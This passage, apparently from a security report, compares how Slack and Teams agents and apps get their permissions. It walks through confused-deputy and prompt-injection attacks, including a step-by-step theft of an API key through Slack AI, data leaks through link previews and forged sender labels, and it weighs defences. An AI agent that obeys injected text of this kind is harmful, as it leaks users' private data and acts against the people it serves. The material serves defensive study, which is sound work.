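The change also weakens Anthropic's argument from June, because Claude now uses personal credentials in shared channels. Unless Priya chooses to review everything, Claude posts most results directly and holds back only those that a check flags as sensitive, such as salaries or layoff plans. Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee", and the check doesn't cover whether the other people in the channel could open the source. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require people to review every result.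 No setting turns the feature off for a whole organisation, although administrators can manage the connectors.

Erin could also handle Carl's case with personal connectors. She could leave a sensitive document store out of the channel's bundle and tell people to use their own connectors for it. Ana could then use Claude with those documents, while Carl could use it only with the ones he can open. However, nothing could use that store overnight.

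#### Cursor's shared agents

Cursor is a coding tool whose agents can work in Slack and Teams. It became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to *Grok Build's Cloud Agents Go Multiplayer Across Slack, Teams and Jira* (Faisal, 2026). A week later, Cursor's *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work* announced that, by default, several people could steer the same agent.

The agent runs under a service account that belongs to the team, so its machine doesn't load the personal files or secrets of whoever started it. It does the work using the sign-in of whoever is currently directing it. If Ana starts a task and Ben redirects it, the agent continues with Ben's permissions, records code changes under his name and bills him for the usage. It also sends requests for approval to him privately.

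To view or steer an agent, a person must belong to the same Cursor team and have their own access to the repository, so Carl can't steer an agent working on the billing code. This comes close to the both-must-allow rule. Cursor can apply it more easily than Anthropic could, because a coding agent mostly works on a repository and Cursor only has to check access to that. Slack still shows the thread to everyone in the channel, so Carl can most likely read whatever the agent posts there.

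Individual sign-in is less convenient. In *Slack Bot linking issues*, a thread on Cursor's support forum from before the change, a customer complained that only the person who had set up the connection could use the agent until others linked their own accounts. The customer wanted the whole team to have access at once. Claude Tag's default setting provides this, with the consequences that Dern describes.

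Cursor's arrangement has exceptions. Agents on a personal machine or in a personal environment fall back to one person's account. Automations, which run without anyone directing them, use the team's credentials.

### Reach, records and departures

The designs differ most in what happens after something goes wrong or somebody leaves:

| Design | What the agent can reach | Whose name the connected system records | How to end the access | If an employee leaves |
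|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag in a channel | whatever administrators attached, for everyone who asks | Claude's service account | remove the bundle | the agent keeps its access |
| Claude Tag with a personal connector | the channel's access and the asker's | the asker, for work through their connector | disconnect the connector | the personal part ends |
| Entra agent user | whatever its own account can open | the agent user | delete the agent identity | the agent keeps its access |
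| Cursor's shared agent | repositories that the person steering can open | the person steering | end that person's access | a colleague with access can take over |

#### Finding the person responsible

Separate accounts make it clear that software acted, but an investigator also needs to know who asked it to. The code changes that Claude proposes on GitHub link back to the Slack thread. But when Pluto Security had Claude create a GitHub issue, Anthropic's network log didn't record it, because the log excludes GitHub traffic. The page for a scheduled job also didn't show who had created the job. An investigator would have to start from GitHub's own records and work back to Slack.

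Microsoft names a human sponsor for an agent, and in Copilot Studio the sponsor is the person who created it. Sign-in logs identify agents, but Microsoft says its audit logs don't by default. The audit logs list an agent user's actions as a user's, so an administrator has to look up the account's ID to see that it belongs to an agent.

Cursor's records name a person immediately. Their weakness is that Ben's name appears on code that an agent wrote, perhaps partly on Ana's instructions, just as Ana's name appeared on the reminder posted by an app.

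#### Ending access

If the firm wants to stop Claude from using the warehouse, an administrator can delete the bundle that contains the connection, which is much simpler than finding 120 personal tokens. Deleting the bundle removes its credentials everywhere at once, though sessions already running may keep them for a short time.

Ending one person's access is harder. Suppose Carl moves to another department and the GitHub administrator revokes his access to all his repositories. With Cursor, he immediately loses the ability to steer agents working on them. With Claude Tag, nothing changes until somebody also removes him from #billing, because Claude never checked his GitHub access. A firm that uses channel-based access therefore has to review channel membership whenever it reviews permissions, as Tenable recommends.

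Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when an administrator deletes an agent identity. According to two pages, the paired agent user is deleted too, but according to the support page, it remains in the tenant, can't sign in and must be deleted manually. The agent loses access either way, but administrators should check for leftover accounts.

#### When staff leave

Continuity is the strongest argument for giving agents their own accounts. Unlike Ana's user token, a service account carries on when she leaves.

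This holds only if the account belongs to the agent. Tenable found that Claude Tag reused the administrator's sign-in for services the administrator had connected, such as Google Drive. If Erin connected Drive with her ordinary account, everyone in the channel could reach whatever her sign-in allowed, and the connection would probably fail when the firm closed her account. Pluto Security advises firms to create a dedicated account for each service, with only the rights the job needs.

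Anyone in a channel can ask Claude to set up a scheduled job, without approval, and the job runs with the channel's access rather than its creator's. According to Pluto Security, the job continues after its creator leaves the organisation and stops only when they are removed from the channel. Deactivating the creator's Slack account removes them, so the firm's usual departure procedure may stop a report that colleagues still need. If an administrator closes only the creator's Claude account, the job may keep running with nobody responsible for it.

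## Apps and agents misled into misusing their permissions

Permissions limit what an app or agent can do, but not who can get it to act. A *confused deputy* is a program that is misled into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. This can happen without anyone stealing a token or breaking into the program.

Suppose Ana has given the reminder app a user token with *chat:write*, and another app merges changes into the firm's billing code when she messages it. The reminder app's developer turns dishonest and sends the code app an instruction in Ana's name. The request passes Slack's two-level check because the token is valid, it has the right scope and Ana may message that app. The message appears to come from Ana, who is allowed to merge changes, so the code app merges one. All the checks work as designed, but none tests whether Ana wanted the change.

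### What the 2022 study measured

Chen and colleagues tested how far such attacks could go in Slack and Teams. Working from outside the platforms, they examined the ways an app can interact with people and other apps, such as sending a message, reacting to one or previewing a link, and looked for places where the runtime check was missing or the platform failed to track who had created something. They then wrote malicious apps and tested them against a few real apps. In each test, they assumed that an attacker had already tricked one user into installing the malicious app and accepting its permissions.

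The estimate of how many apps were exposed is based on the published permissions of 2,460 Slack apps, collected in April 2021, and 1,304 Teams apps, collected that November.

| Weakness | Slack apps | Teams apps |
|---|---|---|
| One app commands another in a user's name | 1,493 (61%) might obey; 563 (23%) had permissions that could be used to send such commands | 427 (33%) accept typed commands |
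| One app takes over another's command or link preview | 1,266 (51%) use commands | 77 (6%) can add link previews |
| An app reads private messages without permission to do so | 11 had the necessary combination of scopes | none, because the features were absent or closed to apps |

These are counts of what the apps' permissions would allow, not of malicious apps or actual attacks. The 61% is a worst case because it includes every Slack app with a scope for reading something in the workspace, even though some of those apps ignore messages from other apps or do nothing risky in response.

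#### Commands in somebody else's name

The Teams app for Bitbucket, a code-hosting service, merged a proposed change when a user typed a short command and then "yes" to confirm. The malicious app could send both messages as the user. It could also get Microsoft's Power Automate app to run the user's automated workflows. On Slack, it could send emails through the MailClark app. The user didn't have to be logged in, and the malicious app could delete its messages afterwards.

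#### Commands and previews taken over

Slack apps can add commands that start with a slash, such as "/zoom" for starting a video call. If two apps had the same command, Slack ran the one from the more recently installed app. An app could also rename its command later without Slack notifying anyone. Researchers installed an app with a harmless command and then renamed the command "/zoom". After that, their own Zoom account started every call that people made with "/zoom".

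Teams didn't let apps add such commands, but an app could replace another app's link preview. Slack would have found it hard to ban duplicate commands, since 270 apps already shared a command with another app.

#### Private messages in previews

When somebody posts a link to a Slack message, Slack can show the message's text below the link. An app that could read and write in Ana's conversation with herself could post a link there to one of Ben's messages in #reorg. Slack would add the text of Ben's message because Ana was allowed to see it, and the app could then read it without the *groups:history* permission. Pinning, starring or reacting to a message gave the app similar ways to read it. Ben couldn't have noticed, because the app was never in the channel.

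Of the 1,640 Slack apps in the catalogue that didn't request permission to read private channels, only 11 had the scopes for this at the time. However, an attacker could write an app that requests exactly those scopes.

### Remedies, replies and later changes

Chen and colleagues suggested splitting the permission to post as a user, so that an app could message people without being able to command other apps. The split wouldn't prevent an app from taking over commands. They also wanted Slack to check the source of a preview before giving its text to an app. A similar check on pinned messages might backfire by giving legitimate apps that need the text a reason to request wider permissions.

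Their broadest remedy was to require a person to click a button before any sensitive action, since apps could type messages but couldn't click buttons. They admitted that requiring confirmation before every exchange between apps would be "user-hostile".

Slack and Microsoft rely on administrators to control installations. They also replied that they regard a workspace as a trusted environment and that an attacker would first have to trick somebody into installing an app. UC Today took Slack's public statement to mean that security is assured only if administrators stick to approved apps. The companies' reply is weak because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an honest app can turn malicious after an attacker compromises it. The Drift thefts later showed that attackers break into the companies behind trusted apps.

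Since then, optional scopes have let Slack users refuse some permissions. Microsoft's stricter default policy on Teams chats should also cover the permission the researchers used to send commands in a user's name. But Slack's *chat:write* still covers messages to both people and apps, and neither company appears to have announced a fix for the takeover of commands and previews or for the leak of private messages. Without a repeat of the experiments, it is unclear which attacks still work.

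### Prompt injection

The 2022 attacks required a malicious app in the workspace. Against an agent, an attacker may need only to write a message.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever the agent has found in channels, files or emails as one body of text. Prompt injection is text in that found material that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional software strictly separates code from data, but agents have no such enforced boundary. Anyone who can post where the agent reads can therefore try to direct it. If the attempt works, the agent does what the attacker wants, using its own permissions or those of the person it is working for.

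Even a channel's description can carry a prompt injection. According to *CVE-2026-24764* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, OpenClaw could include a Slack channel's topic in the model's system prompt until early 2026. The system prompt contains the developer's instructions, which the model is supposed to give the highest priority.

#### Slack AI, August 2024

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a report by an AI security company, describes an attack on the feature that answered questions from a workspace's messages:

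1. A user stores an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel.
2. The attacker, an ordinary member of the workspace, creates a public channel with nobody else in it and posts an instruction for Slack AI there.
3. The user asks Slack AI for the key. Its search finds the user's note and also the attacker's message, because any member may read a public channel.
4. Slack AI obeys the message. Its answer contains a link that looks like a request to sign in again, with the key hidden in the link's address.
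5. The user clicks the link, which sends the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker never had access to the private channel, and the search returned only messages that the user was allowed to read. The answer cited the user's note but not the attacker's message, so the user was unlikely to work out what had happened.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, and that letting all members search public channels was "intended behavior". Slack was right about the search, but the attack depended on Slack AI following instructions in the search results. PromptArmor then published its report, and Slack announced a patch the next day, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

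On 14 August, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files. PromptArmor hadn't tested an attack through a file, but thought a document containing malicious instructions would probably work as well as a message, which would mean the attacker didn't need a Slack account.

#### EchoLeak, 2025

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an attacker outside the organisation could start a data theft with one email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several defences in turn, including Microsoft's detector for injected instructions and its filter for suspicious links.

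Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June, according to Willison (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own systems, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

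Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a security vulnerability, which neither company had done with the 2022 attacks. Vendors and researchers still disagree about how severe such flaws are. In June 2026 the security company Varonis called another Copilot flaw critical, but Microsoft rated it 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026).

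### How often the attacks work in 2026

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave OpenClaw real test accounts for Slack, WhatsApp, Telegram and email, and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They then tried to make it leak files, switch off security settings or send money. The overall success rate of the attacks ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% across five language models. Attacks by email worked 2% to 20% of the time, but attacks from a group chat worked every time with all five models.

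The group-chat figure is based on only 15 cases per model, five of them in Slack. The researchers found a likely cause in OpenClaw's code, which labelled text from emails and documents as tool output but labelled every message from a group member as coming from the user. By default, anyone in the group could also address the agent. A better model can't do much about this, because it receives a stranger's message labelled as the user's.

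Newer models resist crude attacks well. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), published in October, compares attacks that pursue a fixed goal with attacks that stay close to what the user asked for. These are its success rates on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks:

| Aim of the injected text | Claude Opus 5, one attempt | Claude Opus 5, three attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol, three attempts |
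|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed goal | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| A wrong result close to the user's task | 3.4% | 7.5% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| A harmful result close to the user's task | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 5.7% |

A request to send money to a stranger stands out when Ana has asked for a meeting date, but a false date doesn't. Even the low rates matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

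1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and somebody might notice 100 strange messages. Models are also improving. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5, released in September, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, according to *Prompt Injection*, a collection of reports from The Hacker News.

*APEX-Harm* (October 2026) tests agents in shared professional workspaces. Several models were highly robust to injected text. But when attacks were hidden in a script that the agent ran, they succeeded 73% to 84% of the time on average, typically because the agent hadn't checked what the script did.

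A commercial product did much worse in a smaller test. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's agent for office tasks. The user had uploaded a file of instructions found online, five lines of which were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent sent them a Teams message containing hidden images. Opening the message sent the attacker working download links for the user's files. The attack succeeded in all five trials. It also worked with the more advanced of the two available models, Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

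### Which defences help

Suppose Carl tries the Slack AI attack on #reorg. He creates a public channel and posts an instruction in it. Ana then asks an agent, in a direct message, when the reorganisation will be announced. The agent searches with her permissions and finds both Ben's timetable and Carl's instruction to put the timetable into a link to Carl's server.

| Measure | Does it protect the timetable? | What the firm gives up |
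|---|---|---|
| The agent searches only channels that Ana has chosen | yes, unless she has chosen Carl's | answers from channels she doesn't know about |
| The agent can read but can't post elsewhere or send email | no, because the link is in its answer to Ana | Ana has to pass on results herself |
| Ana confirms each message to other people | no, because the answer goes to her | time, and unattended work |
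| The software removes outside links and blocks outside traffic | yes, unless the agent can post where Carl can read | link previews and most of the web |
| Every message shows whether a person or an app wrote it | no, because Carl is a person | nothing, unless the agent then ignores all apps |

#### Narrower reading

An agent that reads less comes across fewer malicious instructions and has less to leak. If Ana's agent had no permission to search private channels, Carl couldn't get the timetable through it, but the agent couldn't answer her question either.

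An agent limited to its user's permissions can still be misled into misusing them. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported a confused-deputy flaw in Microsoft's official connection between AI agents and Azure DevOps, its service for software projects. An invisible comment in a proposed code change could direct a reviewer's agent to access projects that the comment's author couldn't open. The agent had access because it used the reviewer's permissions, as Microsoft intended.

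For Copilot Cowork, PromptArmor mainly recommends removing people's unnecessary access to files. Administrators can also block downloads, which stops the agent from creating the download links. But people can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word, which seems too restrictive for files that staff edit every day.

#### Separating reading from sending

Willison warns that it is dangerous for an agent to combine access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Separating reading from sending is meant to prevent this combination. For example, one agent could read a private channel such as #reorg but not post, while another could post reminders but not read private channels.

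*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports a June 2026 test of a small model without any defences. The model obeyed injected instructions in 58% of Slack tests, where its job involved actions such as posting a message, but never in office tasks such as summarising a calendar. The model was weak and the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so the gap might be smaller for a stronger agent.

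An agent that can only read can still do harm through its answers. Slack AI leaked the key in an answer, and a false date can mislead Ana even if nothing leaves the firm. The separation also makes an agent much less useful for jobs such as collecting updates from five channels and posting a summary in a sixth.

#### Human confirmation

Confirmation works only if it covers the right actions and a person has to give it. Bitbucket's app asked for confirmation, but another app could type the answer. Copilot Cowork asks before it messages somebody else, but not before it messages its own user, and the attack used that exception. The Hacker News also describes a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, that let a malicious web page change the agent's settings and run code without the developer seeing an approval request.

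Zhao and colleagues had better results with fixed rules that checked each action before OpenClaw carried it out. The rules allowed the action, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. The rules and a filter for suspicious text together stopped every attack in the test. During ordinary work, the rules sent only eight of 899 actions for review and blocked one.

This suggests that confirmation needn't be as disruptive as Chen and colleagues feared. But the researchers wrote seven of the rules for the kinds of attack they then tested, and they tried the defence with only one model. They expect more interruptions where more of the tools are sensitive. A job that runs at night would have to wait until morning for approval or go ahead without it.

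#### Blocked outbound traffic

Claude Tag's proxy blocks connections to addresses that aren't on the permitted list. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* reports that Claude also refused every prompt injection the testers tried, but the proxy is more dependable because it still works if the model is fooled.

Link previews can get around such a block. When an agent posts a link, Slack's servers fetch the page to make a preview. If the agent has put private data in the link's address, that request delivers the data to the attacker, even though the agent never contacted an outside site. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* demonstrates this with an older Slack connection made by Anthropic. An agent that could post only in one private channel could still leak data to outsiders. *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, rates the flaw 9.3 and describes the connection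 as deprecated.

TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that PromptArmor found the same risk in Teams, Slack and Discord in 2026. Slack previews links in apps' messages by default, but an app can turn this off for each message it posts (Willison, 2024). For an agent that reads private channels, this is probably the least disruptive protection, since colleagues lose only a picture and a title. The link remains, so someone could still click it.

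Blocking other traffic limits the agent more, because an agent that can reach only approved sites can't research a new supplier. It also doesn't prevent leaks within the firm. If Carl's instruction made the agent post the timetable in #general, no data would leave Slack. In *APEX-Harm*, injected text caused leaks inside the organisation substantially more often than leaks to outsiders.

#### Marking who wrote a message

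In 2022 Slack told apps whether a message came from a person or from an app acting for that person, but it didn't do this for emoji reactions. Teams didn't make the distinction even for messages. Reliable labels showing whether a person or an app acted would help against the attack on Bitbucket's app, and separating the user's messages from those of other group members would address the fault in OpenClaw.

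Claude Tag makes a similar distinction. According to Tenable, if a company restricts who can use Claude, Claude treats other people's messages in a thread as untrusted. It is less clear how Claude handles messages from bots. *Tego AI Finds Claude Tag Slack Integration Can Trigger Unauthorized Enterprise Actions*, an account of the security company Tego AI's findings, reports that Anthropic denied that bots' messages start a Claude session under the default settings. But Anthropic also writes in its documentation that Claude may respond to messages that don't mention it if it judges that they need a reply, which leaves the question unresolved.

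A label helps only if the model interprets it correctly. Choi and colleagues added text to the body of a message to imitate the label of a second message from a trusted sender. The platform's real label was correct, but models often treated the forged one as genuine. Against agents with advanced defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. In one attack, a GitHub comment appeared to come from a project's maintainer, and coding agents ran the command it contained.

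Software outside the model can check the real label before the model reads a message and, for instance, drop every message from an app. This is hard to fool, but it prevents useful cooperation between apps. An agent that investigates failures would no longer see a monitoring bot's alerts, even though the firm may have added the agent to the channel to read them.
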